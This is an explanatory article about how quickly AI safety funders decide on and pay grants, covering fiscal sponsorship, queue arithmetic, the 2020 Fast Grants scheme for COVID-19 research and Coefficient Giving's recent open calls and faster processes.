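# How fast AI safety funders decide: grant turnaround times and fast-grant mechanisms for new projects

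## What is being timed between application and payment

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through loss of human control over them. Philanthropy funds much of the work outside companies and governments, and most of that money comes from a small number of foundations, pooled funds and rich individuals. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave about $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on November 1, 2026. Some schemes give individuals a few thousand dollars at a time to try out an idea.

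Grant turnaround time is the time from a complete application to money in the grantee's account. It consists of decision time, which runs from the complete application to a yes or no, and payment time, which runs from a yes to the money's arrival. Some funders take rolling applications, which can be submitted at any time. Others run funding rounds, in which all applications share a deadline and evaluators compare and decide on them together. A fast grant comes from a scheme designed to decide within days or a few weeks, usually on a short application. Several such schemes in AI safety followed the model of Fast Grants, a programme for COVID-19 research that began in 2020. People in the field still disagree about how much checking a funder can skip before it starts funding worse projects.

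### One project, stage by stage

In a hypothetical project, two founders want $120,000 for six months to build a tool that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Both still have jobs, neither has savings, and they have not set up a company or a charity.

Writing the application need not take long. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, estimates 45 minutes for a request of this size. Coefficient Giving asks applicants for around 20 hours, spread over the whole investigation. The founders' bigger problem is that they have no legal entity to receive a grant. Some grantmakers can pay only US public charities. The most common of these, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*, are private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants).

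The usual way round this is a fiscal sponsor. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes a sponsor as an established nonprofit that receives and holds the money, enables the project to pay salaries, files the returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose. Ashgro, which specialises in AI safety projects, typically charges 5 to 10% of a project's revenue, or $6,000 to $12,000 on our founders' grant.

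Sponsors have their own waiting times. According to HCB's *How quickly will I hear back after applying?*, adult-led groups get a reply within about two weeks, followed by onboarding and a signed agreement. NOPI's *What is Fiscal Sponsorship?* gives four to six weeks before first contact, and NOPI takes on new projects only once a quarter. Founding a charity takes longer. In early 2026 the IRS, the US tax authority, issued 80% of its decisions on full applications for tax exemption within 191 days. For the short form, it issued 80% within 22 days, but that form is for organisations expecting no more than $50,000 a year, which rules our founders out. Chris Akin of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says sponsorship let it launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own", but his testimonial appears in *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, where Rethink Priorities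 advertises its services as a sponsor.

Measured decision time depends partly on when the funder requires a fiscal sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, requires individuals to have a sponsorship agreement before they apply, so the weeks spent arranging it aren't counted. Coefficient Giving can fund individuals directly. It can also fund an organisation without tax-exempt status if the organisation legally exists and has a bank account in its own name, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*.

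After an application is submitted, the funder first checks that the project is in scope and that it can legally support it. It may also reject weak applications at this stage. In a $1 million round that the new initiative grantmaking.ai ran in 2026, the organisers screened out 143 of 581 applications. The most common cause of delay at this stage is presumably that nobody has opened the application yet. A promised "response" may also be only initial feedback rather than a decision. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme, aims to give initial feedback within 21 days, and that feedback can be an invitation to a call.

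Someone then evaluates the project in depth. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months, and a complex or multi-year one takes four to six. Evaluators send written questions, arrange calls and consult specialists, and each of these steps depends on another person's availability. Two founders without a track record will probably need references or an interview more than a known organisation would, and any delay in their own replies also adds to the turnaround time.

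The decision itself can be quick. At Coefficient Giving, the investigator writes up the case and senior staff usually decide within one to two weeks. Occasionally they want a narrower project or an extra hire, and the proposal goes back to the applicants for revision.

Approval at this point is still conditional on due diligence, which covers identity, legality, conflicts of interest and use of funds and is separate from judging the project's merit. For a US charity, Coefficient Giving normally needs only to confirm the organisation's status in the IRS database. For a foreign nonprofit, due diligence commonly takes 45 to 90 days and includes a sanctions check on key staff. Our founders therefore recover some of the time they spent finding a US sponsor. Reversals are rare, since more than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved have been paid.

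Under Coefficient Giving's rules for institutions, a grant takes effect by default when the last party signs the agreement, and spending before that date does not count towards it. Founders who resign on the day they are approved therefore cannot charge expenses from the weeks between approval and signing to the grant, which is a problem for those without savings.

Suppose all goes fairly well, and a new project signs with a sponsor in three weeks, gets a decision eight weeks after applying, and is paid 22 days later. The funder has kept its promise of a decision in eight weeks, but the turnaround time from application to payment is about 11 weeks, and the founders have waited about 14 weeks since they began looking for a sponsor.

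### Target, average, slow tail, payment

A target is the decision time a funder intends to meet. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) aimed to decide within eight weeks on most applications to its capacity-building team, which funds training, events and other support for the field, but warned that complex proposals could take longer. Targets can also become outdated. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, states a target of six to eight weeks but warns on its application form of longer waits at the moment.

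An average decision time depends on which applications it includes. In a reply to *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, an Effective Altruism Forum post complaining about how one funder handled an application, someone from the funder's side gave mean decision times across its funds: 14 days for people who had applied in the last 30 days, 23 for the last 60 and 25 for the last 90. Nobody who applied in the last 30 days can have waited longer than that, so a short window leaves out the slow cases, and its lower mean doesn't necessarily show that the funds had become faster. The median for the 90-day group was 20 days, five below the mean, which usually means that a minority waited much longer than the rest.

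A minority of applications take much longer than the rest. According to an older description of Open Philanthropy's process, an investigation took a week or less for some small, urgent or familiar cases and six to nine months or more for large or complicated ones. Approval then took around a month, and occasionally three to six months or longer. Someone deciding when to leave a job would need to know how long it takes for, say, nine in ten applicants to get an answer. The IRS publishes its times in roughly that form, but none of the grantmakers' figures above are given that way.

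The wait between approval and payment can vary widely by type of grantee. In 2024, the median time from the approval stage to payment at Coefficient Giving was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities, 40 days for international nonprofits, 50 days for US universities, and 76 days for international universities. Even in urgent cases, Open Philanthropy's staff generally could not process a grant in fewer than five business days.

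### A long wait and an unknown one

Founders who know they will hear in exactly twelve weeks can keep their jobs until then, agree a provisional leaving date and tell a first hire when to expect news. If the answer may come at any time between week 2 and week 22, the average wait is still twelve weeks, but they cannot plan around it. Each week they have to decide again whether to turn down other work for a grant that may not come, and after a while they cannot tell whether approval is taking a long time or an email has gone missing.

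This last possibility is real. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, the 2023 announcement of a faster grant round, Oliver Habryka complained that applicants to existing funders could wait months, often without updates, and that the uncertainty distorted organisations' strategies and made small experiments burdensome. A commenter replied that funders in this community tended to miss their promised dates, and asked why the new scheme would be different. An applicant whose email had bounced wrote months after the organisers' estimated reply date of around August 14 to ask whether the silence meant a rejection.

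Grantees in other fields describe similar problems. Simply Secure's *Funding Process* reports that over two-thirds of the grantees it covers from GCE, a funder outside AI safety, found the process long, difficult and opaque. Some found it especially stressful not to know whether to expect a final decision or just another request for documents. After surveying its own grantees, GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, resolved to ask about their deadlines early and to be open when a timeline slips. The survey had only 32 responses, and neither source compared a long certain wait with a shorter uncertain one, so the case that uncertainty is worse rests mainly on the planning argument. Still, funders can reduce the uncertainty without adding reviewers by giving applicants an honest estimate such as "not before March".

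### Rounds and queues

Part of the wait is arithmetic. Suppose a funder closes a round every T months and announces its decisions E months after each deadline. An application that is ready on the day of the deadline waits E months. One that is ready a day later has to sit out almost a whole cycle first, and waits nearly E + T. If projects become ready evenly through the year, the average time to the next deadline is T/2, so:

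average wait = E + T/2

If a funder runs a round every six months and takes three months to evaluate applications, applicants wait three to nine months, depending on when they are ready to apply, and six on average. A promise of decisions "three months after the deadline" describes the shortest wait. Halving the evaluation to six weeks or running rounds twice as often would each cut the average to four and a half months. More frequent rounds would reduce the longest wait further, to six months rather than seven and a half. In practice, people hurry to meet deadlines, so fewer of them wait a full cycle than this calculation implies. But missing a deadline can mean a long delay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund considers late applications only for its next round, unless they receive one of its faster speculation grants.

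Rolling applications remove the deadline and put a queue in its place. Here the relation is:

average wait = applications pending / applications decided per week

If a funder has 120 applications pending and decides 15 a week, the average wait is eight weeks. This is Little's law, which holds for long-run averages when the backlog is neither growing nor shrinking, regardless of the order in which reviewers work. The order does affect individual applicants. If reviewers always take the easy applications first, the hard ones wait longer.

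If 18 applications arrive each week while the reviewers still decide 15, the backlog grows by three a week. After half a year it reaches 198, and a new applicant waits about 13 weeks, even though the reviewers are working as fast as before. If arrivals then drop back to 15 a week, the backlog stays at 198 because the reviewers are only keeping pace. To clear the extra 78 applications in another half-year, they would have to decide 18 a week throughout.

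### Why new projects feel it most

New applicants tend to wait longer than established organisations and have less to live on in the meantime. Coefficient Giving sometimes skips the first stage of its process for a renewal that is not much larger than the previous grant, and investigations of renewals can be simpler. An established organisation can also usually pay its staff from reserves or other grants while it waits.

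Our two founders also haven't left their jobs yet. They would be unwise to resign before the grant is secure, so a notice period of a month or more may follow the 14 weeks. If one of them accepts a promotion in week ten, the project may well end without any funder having rejected it, and the funder will record it as an ordinary withdrawal, if at all.

Other funders can lengthen the wait too. Donors sometimes hold back to see whether someone else will fund a project first, which Habryka calls "donor-chicken". They may worry that $60,000 will be wasted on a project that needs $120,000 and never finds the rest, or they may hope that another donor will pay the whole bill. If one funder needs 8 weeks to decide and another needs 13, the founders wait 13 weeks when both work at the same time, but 21 when the second starts only after the first has said yes. If each waits for the other, neither starts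 until one gives way. This is less of a problem for an organisation that already has several funders, because a new donor can be fairly sure that the work will go ahead.

As of November 2026, Manifund lists decision times ranging from an average of five days for BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants to up to three months for Coefficient Giving's open calls. It lists about four weeks for BlueDot's larger Seed Grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round took longer than any of these in 2026, with a little over five months between the April 22 deadline and the September 30 announcement.

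## Fast Grants for COVID-19 research, 2020

*How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023) traces Fast Grants to a March 2020 conversation between Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. US scientists who wanted to move existing grants to COVID-19 work were waiting for permission, and the two men thought the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest source of research grants, was too slow for a pandemic. With Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, they opened Fast Grants about ten days after having the idea.

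Cowen chaired the Mercatus Center, a think tank at his university that already ran Emergent Ventures, a quick grant programme for work outside biomedicine. Mercatus handled the money for Fast Grants and took less than 3% in overhead. Cowen announced the scheme on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020), with more than $10 million available. Fast Grants promised a decision within 48 hours. As a precedent, Cowen cited the wartime US National Defense Research Committee, which could review a research project within a week and authorise it the next day.

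### From application to payment

The eligibility rules screened out some applicants before anyone read an application. According to the University of Guelph's notice to its researchers, applicants had to be principal investigators (scientists who run their own lab or research programme) at an academic institution and already working on a project that could help against COVID-19 within six months. They could be in any country and ask for $10,000 to $500,000. The form took about half an hour to complete. Proposals were no longer than two pages, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which published a memo urging the NIH to learn from the model.

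In *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours*, Piper (2020) reported for Vox that each application went to a volunteer from a panel of 20. Silvana Konermann, a biochemist at Stanford, led the panel, and most of its members were early-career scientists from leading universities and labs. They scored the applications in purpose-built software and gave preference to inexpensive projects that would produce results quickly. At least three reviewers read every application that won money, but only one or two of them had to think the project very much worth funding. The panel sent its recommendations to Emergent Ventures, where Cowen made the final decisions. By comparison, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful NIH application, in three phases.

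According to *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), the founders' account for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, four part-time staff spent a few hours a week on the scheme once it was running, and each reviewer gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours. The scheme received more than 6,000 applications, or about 300 per reviewer, so the panel had roughly four to eight minutes for each one. Strong applications with three readers must have taken longer, so many weaker ones got only a quick look. *Nature* reported in *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) that at least three people read every application, funded or not. That would leave each reader less than three minutes per application, so the founders' narrower claim, which covers only funded applications, seems more likely.

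The money went to the scientist's university, which could keep at most 10% for overhead. Cowen promised to pay as fast as the university could receive the money, usually within a week according to *Fast Grants*, a page by The Audacious Project, one of the donors. Grantees sent monthly updates for the next six months, and each could be a single paragraph. They also had to post their papers as preprints, public drafts that appear before peer review. They could change their plans freely as long as they spent the money on COVID-19 research.

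### Whether the 48-hour promise held

The promise had an exception at launch. Applications opened on Tuesday, April 7, but the team planned to make no awards before Sunday, April 12, so that reviewers could get a sense of the standard, according to the scheme's website, as quoted by Business Insider India. Successful applicants from the first day therefore waited about five days for approval.

After that, the founders say, they gave out the first round within 48 hours. At least one grant took longer. Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrics professor at the University of Toronto, applied on April 6, got his approval on April 16 and had the money on April 20, according to Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. The decision took ten days and the payment another four, though the application date may be slightly off, since April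 6 is a day before the official opening. Even counting from April 12, the decision took twice as long as promised.

Some other applicants probably waited longer still, because the money ran out. The team closed applications after less than a week, and on April 21 Piper reported 67 awards worth $12 million. By June the total was 127 awards worth about $21 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. Applications were still closed, so the other 60 grants presumably went to people who had applied in April and had to wait for new donations.

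When the scheme reopened in July, the Fast Grants (2020) notice to applicants promised a decision within 14 days instead of 48 hours. The founders explain that later grants often required a closer look at earlier results. Later accounts that give two weeks are therefore mostly describing the July promise. The scheme seems to have made decisions within 48 hours for part of the first round, but a funder planning to copy it would do better to assume two weeks.

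Payment of Maguire's grant took four days, compared with a median of 76 days for Coefficient Giving's grants to universities outside the US. This shows that a university can accept money within a week, although one grant made in an emergency can't show what is normal.

### How many applicants got money

Fast Grants received about 4,000 applications in its first week, though its founders had expected a few hundred at most. By the end of 2020 it had raised over $50 million and made some 260 grants, or roughly $190,000 per grant.

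Fast Grants funded about 4% of applications that year, based on 260 grants and the founders' total of more than 6,000 applications. Using only the first week's 4,000 applications gives 6.5%, which is too high because the 260 grants include those from a later round that brought in more applications. The share was lower in April. Piper put it at under 1%, although her figures of 67 awards and 4,000 proposals give about 1.7%. She puts the NIH's success rate at about 20%.

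The short application form made the low success rate tolerable. Roughly 24 out of 25 applicants got nothing, but if all 6,000 took the intended half-hour, they spent about 3,000 hours in total, or some 12 hours for each grant made. A scheme that asked for 20 hours per application and funded the same share would use about 500 hours of applicants' time per grant.

### Other research money in 2020

The founders compared themselves with the NIH, where they say a decision typically takes 200 to 600 days. The US government also had faster routes in 2020. *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, covers two of them. Congress lets the National Science Foundation (NSF), a smaller agency that funds science in general, skip outside peer review for certain grants, and the NSF used two existing programmes of this kind, RAPID and EAGER. The NIH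 has to use outside reviewers for most grants, but it created a fast programme, RADx-Tech, for companies making COVID-19 tests.

| Scheme | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, ordinary grants | Decision (a16z) | 200 to 600 days |
| NIH R01, a major research grant | Wait to receive the grant (FAS) | About 8 to 20 months |
| NIH RADx-Tech | Average time to funding, successful applicants (IFP) | 35 days |
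| NSF RAPID and EAGER | Usual time to funding (IFP) | Under a month |
| Fast Grants, from July 2020 | Promised decision (Fast Grants) | 14 days |
| Fast Grants, April 2020 | Promised decision (Marginal Revolution) | 48 hours |

The NSF made over 800 pandemic-related grants in 2020, worth $140 million, nearly all of them through these internally reviewed programmes. It made about three times as many grants as Fast Grants did, and their average size was similar. A government agency could evidently make grants within weeks when the law let its own staff decide. RADx-Tech took only 35 days even with outside reviewers, but it relied on experienced people from industry who worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay.

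Fast Grants' advantage over the NSF was mainly that it started earlier. The NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May and the NIH's in September, and in April Konermann told Piper that the faster government programmes were only just starting. A virologist with an idea in the second week of April may have been able to get funding from Fast Grants a few weeks sooner than from the NSF and several months sooner than from the NIH.

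### What the recipients said

The founders later surveyed their grantees, and about 80 replied. Of these, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. *Nature* reported 67% for the second figure. The difference is two or three respondents and might be due to late replies.

About 180 of the 260 recipients are missing from these figures. The share of all recipients giving the second answer would be about 20% if none of the missing recipients would have given it, and nearly 90% if all of them would have. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but people whose grant made a big difference to them may have been more willing to reply.

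Recipients can reliably report whether they had other money in April 2020 and whether they could have started without the grant. They are less reliable on what would have happened next, and they have some reason to be generous to a funder they may want to approach again. "Would not have happened" could also mean either never or not as soon. When Cowen and his colleagues informally asked applicants about their other funding, many expected money in six months, or four with luck, as Inside Philanthropy reported. For them, the alternative to a Fast Grant was probably a delay. The founders concede that most recipients might have raised the money eventually, and their best guess is that the scheme sped up some important work by perhaps six months, which is a long time in a pandemic.

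The survey can't show whether the panel chose well, because it didn't include rejected applicants. A better test would compare the lowest-scoring winners with the highest-scoring rejected applicants on when they got funding, what they published and whether anyone used it. Fast Grants would suit such a study because it had thousands of scored applications, and Collison told Piper that even the median one was very strong. The founders said in 2021 that they planned to look more closely at the projects, but no study with a comparison group seems to have followed.

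The available data on results are paper counts. In 2021 the founders found about 356 papers that credited Fast Grants, or roughly seven per million dollars. For the NIH, *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives 14,654 papers from $4.2 billion, or about three and a half per million. These rates don't show that Fast Grants was twice as productive, because a paper can credit several funders and the two counts cover different periods. The largest share of the NIH money, $1.3 billion, also went through a single type of large award. Neither count measures the papers' quality.

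### A saliva test and a drug trial

The founders' favourite example is SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 saliva test from a team at Yale. The team showed that testing saliva can work as well as using a nasopharyngeal swab, which a trained person has to push deep into the nose. Swabs and trained staff were scarce early in the pandemic, so the result was most useful if it came quickly. According to the founders, the team could not get timely funding from Yale's School of Public Health, although Yale had an endowment of over $30 billion.

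The grant may well have been decisive for the Yale team, but its effect on saliva testing as a whole is less clear because other groups were working on the same idea. Fast Grants also paid for a University of Toronto study to validate a saliva test. If the Yale team had stalled, another might have succeeded somewhat later. The survey covered only recipients' own work, so a project would count as impossible without the grant even if a second lab was about to do the same thing.

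The largest Fast Grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada, who co-leads the TOGETHER trial, a large placebo-controlled trial that tests several COVID-19 treatments at once. Fast Grants had already funded a separate project of his. In October 2021 his team reported that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, reduced hospital admissions by up to 30%. Ontario had added the drug to its clinical guidelines by January 2022, when Borthwick described the trial, though other trials still need to confirm the result. The founders' 2021 essay mentions an interim result of about 40% for an unnamed generic drug. This was probably the same trial, and if so, the reported effect was smaller by publication. FAS later cited the 40% figure as evidence for fast funding.

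Mills said that no traditional source would have paid for TOGETHER, and that quick money helped the team start recruiting patients in Brazil. Fast Grants also paid for a number of trials in the US, but very few took place, which the founders blame mostly on slow approvals from universities' ethics boards and similar bodies. Waiting for approval used up the months that the quick grants had saved. A faster grant brings results forward only if lack of money was delaying the project.

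### The critics and the founders' reply

Sceptics of rapid grants told Piper that hurried reviewers have to rely on vague signs of quality, so they may approve famous scientists and universities and overlook good work by lesser-known researchers. The results at Fast Grants are consistent with this. The founders had expected to fund mainly people outside the most prestigious institutions, because they assumed top universities would have plenty of money. Instead, a large fraction of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, although the scoring gave no formal credit for an applicant's institution.

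The founders took this as a sign of how badly even elite labs were struggling for funds, and many of those labs had little or no other money for the work. But a panel drawn from top universities, with a few minutes per application, could easily have favoured familiar names without meaning to. We would need to know where the rejected applicants worked to tell the two explanations apart. Mills credits the scheme's success to its backing people with a record of high productivity, but this approach puts young scientists without such a record at a disadvantage.

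Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge who was broadly sympathetic, told *Nature* it was still unclear whether the projects matched traditionally funded work in quality and impact. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, defended the slower agencies, saying they spend taxpayers' money and have much less room for failure. Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science, who welcomes new ways of funding science, told Stiffman that many such efforts are well intentioned but lack good evidence that they worked.

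Konermann replied that the review was "very much rigorous peer review, it was just accelerated". But the founders admit that they did not try "to optimize for perfection or fairness", and they worried more about missing important work than about looking silly. They doubt that more reviewer time would have changed many decisions. Piper adds that slow review has the same weakness, because reviewers tend to disagree about which of the good projects are best. Cowen suggested using this approach for 5 or 10% of grant-making, or maybe more, and no one proposed running all of science this way.

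Fast Grants had a strong case for accepting some bad grants. In a crisis, one very good test or drug can make up for many failures, as IFP argues, and a typical failure cost Fast Grants about $190,000. The universities' ethics and safety offices could still stop dangerous work. The claim that longer review would have changed little is weaker because it rests on the founders' impression. They could have checked it cheaply by giving a second panel a few hundred of the same applications and a month to read them.

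### What made the speed possible

Fast Grants could skip most due diligence because universities had already done it. Every applicant had been through academic hiring and had an employer with a payroll, an accounts department and an ethics board. The grant topped up work already in progress, and rejected applicants still had their jobs. The two founders requesting $120,000 have none of this. A fiscal sponsor would handle their administration but wouldn't vouch for their ability as researchers. Their grant would also have to support the whole organisation, so approving it by mistake could lead both founders to resign from their jobs for a project that fails, while rejecting it by mistake could end a viable one.

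The reviewers also had an undisputed goal, which was to find work that would help against COVID-19 within six months. A virologist can often tell from two pages whether a project might do that. People in AI safety share a broad aim but disagree about which research serves it, and six months may be too short to find out. Letting one or two enthusiastic reviewers approve a grant would protect unusual AI safety projects, but it would also make the decision depend heavily on who happened to read the application.

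The reviewers' expertise is the easiest part of Fast Grants to reproduce. Twenty reviewers working 20 to 40 hours each is 400 to 800 hours, which AI safety funders could probably find for a single round. But specialists in a small field are more likely to know the applicants or compete with them for the same money, and checking for conflicts of interest takes time. It may also be harder to find volunteers every few months than once in an emergency. Cowen told Inside Philanthropy that speed is partly a matter of deciding to do it and putting your best people on it full time.

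A professor who wants to add an AI safety project to an existing lab is in much the same position as the virologists were, and a funder could reasonably decide on her application within two weeks, based on a two-page form. For a new organisation, the funder would have to do some of the checking that Fast Grants left to the universities, or keep the first grant small enough that a wrong decision would lose little money.

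## Coefficient Giving and the fast calls of OpenAI and the UK government

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself and only occasionally runs open calls for applications. When its staff approach a possible grantee, the first stage is called Strong Interest. The investigator (the staff member responsible for the grant) talks to the possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves more time. This spares people from preparing detailed plans that have little chance of funding. Applicants to an open call have already sent a proposal, so the investigator can skip this stage and sometimes go straight to seeking approval.

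In a full investigation, the investigator asks why the project would matter, what could go wrong, and how the applicant would use a larger or smaller grant. The write-up then goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for discretionary grants, which don't need the standard approval.

Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally doesn't pay grants itself. After approving a grant internally, it recommends it to a separate grantmaking entity or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks and makes the formal decision. The 2024 median payment times cover the period after approval, but Coefficient Giving describes the starting point once as the internal approval stage and once as formal approval, so the times may or may not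 include a week or two of internal discussion. It gives typical ranges and targets for decision times, but no measured figures.

### What the open calls promised

The funder's recent calls had different timetables. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research, with grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed on January 25, 2026. Two other Coefficient Giving calls were still open in November 2026. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* supports training, events, media and other work that brings people into the field. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* covers courses, fellowships and conferences on a wider range of subjects.

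| Call | First answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research (closed April 2025) | Within 2 weeks of a 300-word expression of interest | Roughly 2 months after the full proposal |
| AI governance (closed January 2026) | Within 3 weeks of a one-hour form, for most people within 1 | Up to 3 weeks after the full proposal to decide whether to investigate, then the investigation |
| Capacity-building (open) | No separate first stage | Most within 3 months |
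| Programs and events (open) | No separate first stage | Most within 3 months |

The three-month figure assumes that applicants answer questions promptly. They can ask for a faster decision, but the funder doesn't guarantee one.

Applicants to the governance call heard back quickly at first but could still wait a long time for money. Suppose a project used up both three-week limits, then had a typical investigation of one to three months, one or two weeks of internal approval and 22 days until payment. That would take about 14 to 24 weeks, plus the time spent writing the full proposal, which Coefficient Giving estimated at two to six hours. Most applicants got through the first two steps faster. Those rejected after the short first form had spent only about an hour on it and usually heard within a week. Under the capacity-building call, everyone completes the full application, and a rejection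 can take three months.

The two founders who want $120,000 for a tool to test AI systems could have applied to the 2025 technical call, although new organisations faced a higher bar and more due diligence there. By November 2026 neither open call suited them, because the capacity-building call isn't primarily for technical research and the other funds programmes and events. Coefficient Giving closed its governance call to give staff more time to find and fill gaps in the field, so someone who finished a governance proposal in February 2026 could no longer submit it there. Funders' average decision times don't include this kind of delay.

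### Small requests and a published maximum

A stated maximum response time can put off people who would have had a quick answer. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, wrote a forum post about projects that needed money. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy replied that the post had led his organisation to plan a $5,000 grant to Arb, a research group, for an overview of AI safety in 2024. Arb had already raised about $10,000 elsewhere. Putz pointed out that the project would have qualified for the capacity-building call.

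Chen said he wouldn't have thought of applying because he believed that Open Philanthropy mostly funded projects seeking $100,000 or more, he expected the form to take between three hours and two days, and three months seemed too slow for such a small project. Putz replied that his team made many grants below $100,000, and guessed that this one would have taken significantly less than three months. According to the form, only people asking for more than $500,000 should expect to wait the full three months or longer. Chen admitted that he had read "3 months or less" as "about 3 months", because he had learned to read organisations' published timelines that way.

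Putz was guessing about a single project, so we can't infer from his reply how long small grants usually took. The funder could have settled this by publishing its median time for requests under $100,000. It has since moved further away from the smallest grants. In its governance call, it asked applicants whose projects needed less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first, and in September 2026 it handed its career grants to BlueDot Impact.

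### Faster decisions in 2026

Coefficient Giving has shortened its grant investigations and cut steps that caused delay, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. The funder made these changes mainly because its staff think AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. They also want organisations to have time to grow before a possible wave of new donations. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025.

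Coefficient Giving cites an initial $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, as an example of the new pace. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The 12 days exclude legal checks and payment, and the funder chose a flattering example. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so a reviewer could confirm his mathematical ability quickly, which isn't true of most applicants. Still, the case shows that a large sum alone doesn't require months of review. The capacity-building form listed a wait of at least three months for requests a twentieth the size. Most of that time is presumably spent finding out whether less famous applicants can do the work, and waiting for an investigator to become free. Coefficient Giving gave no new figure for the length of a typical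 investigation when it announced the changes.

The funder does most of its checking before it pays. By default it doesn't require written reports, although the law or its partners may require them for some grants, including those to individuals and for-profit companies. Investigators commonly ask for an update about every six months, and some small grants get no check-ins at all. These light checks are unlikely to replace the scrutiny lost in a shorter investigation, though renewals can make up for some of it. In the governance call, the funder typically preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider more once it had seen results.

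### Project Tailwind

On September 9, 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. The funder's *About Project Tailwind* describes recruiting applicants through talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, and pitch days run with other organisations.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can ask for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, or more than $20 million to build a very large one. They first express interest, and staff invite promising candidates to send a proposal. The strongest can go straight to a short pitch meeting. After the meeting, the funder aims to make "a rapid decision" and pay shortly afterwards, but it doesn't specify how many days either will take.

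The main attraction for our two founders is that the smallest grants don't require a legal entity, so they could apply before finding a fiscal sponsor. They would need a bigger plan, because $120,000 is below the minimum. If the first months went well, they could apply for more money before the grant ended.

However, Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission. It automatically filters out any that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems flag as AI-generated, and it may stop accepting submissions if too many arrive. A founder who has heard nothing after six weeks could still be in the queue or could have been filtered out on the first day. The governance call, by contrast, planned to reply to everyone. Writing to thousands of people individually would take staff time that Tailwind wants to spend on its best candidates. But the funder could avoid most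 of the uncertainty by announcing that anyone who hears nothing within a set number of weeks should assume they were rejected.

### Why the funder takes months

The funder's own explanation is mostly about staff. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. Over 230 working days, that is about $130,000 a day, slightly more than our founders' whole request. At that rate, an investigator who spent a week on their application would delay about $650,000 of other grants. The calculation is crude, because a small grant may start an important organisation, but it explains why a large funder would rather leave small requests to others.

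The shortage also depends on how the funder uses the staff it has. It now puts much of its effort into what it calls active grantmaking, in which staff define a project, find someone to lead it and persuade that person to take the money. This takes far more staff time than reviewing applications. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the funder does this because it receives no promising applications for most of the work it considers desirable. If so, answering applicants faster would not fill those gaps, but active grantmaking still means longer waits or closed calls for people who do apply.

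A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that staff were the limit. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

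Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can do good work and still have a funding gap. It may want other donors to stay independent, or its next project may not meet the funder's standard. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when staff did not have time to look again. Or it may be waiting for a renewal review that nobody has time to start. He also said he had specific information that made him doubt some of the other fund's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen differently.

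His point about private information is the best argument for a slower review, since someone reading an application quickly would miss it. But he gave no examples, so outsiders can't judge how often it matters. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving share what it knows with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which might improve that fund's decisions without adding months to them. Muehlhauser partly conceded the objection about the renewal queue, because some organisations the funder already rates highly are waiting only for someone to look at their case.

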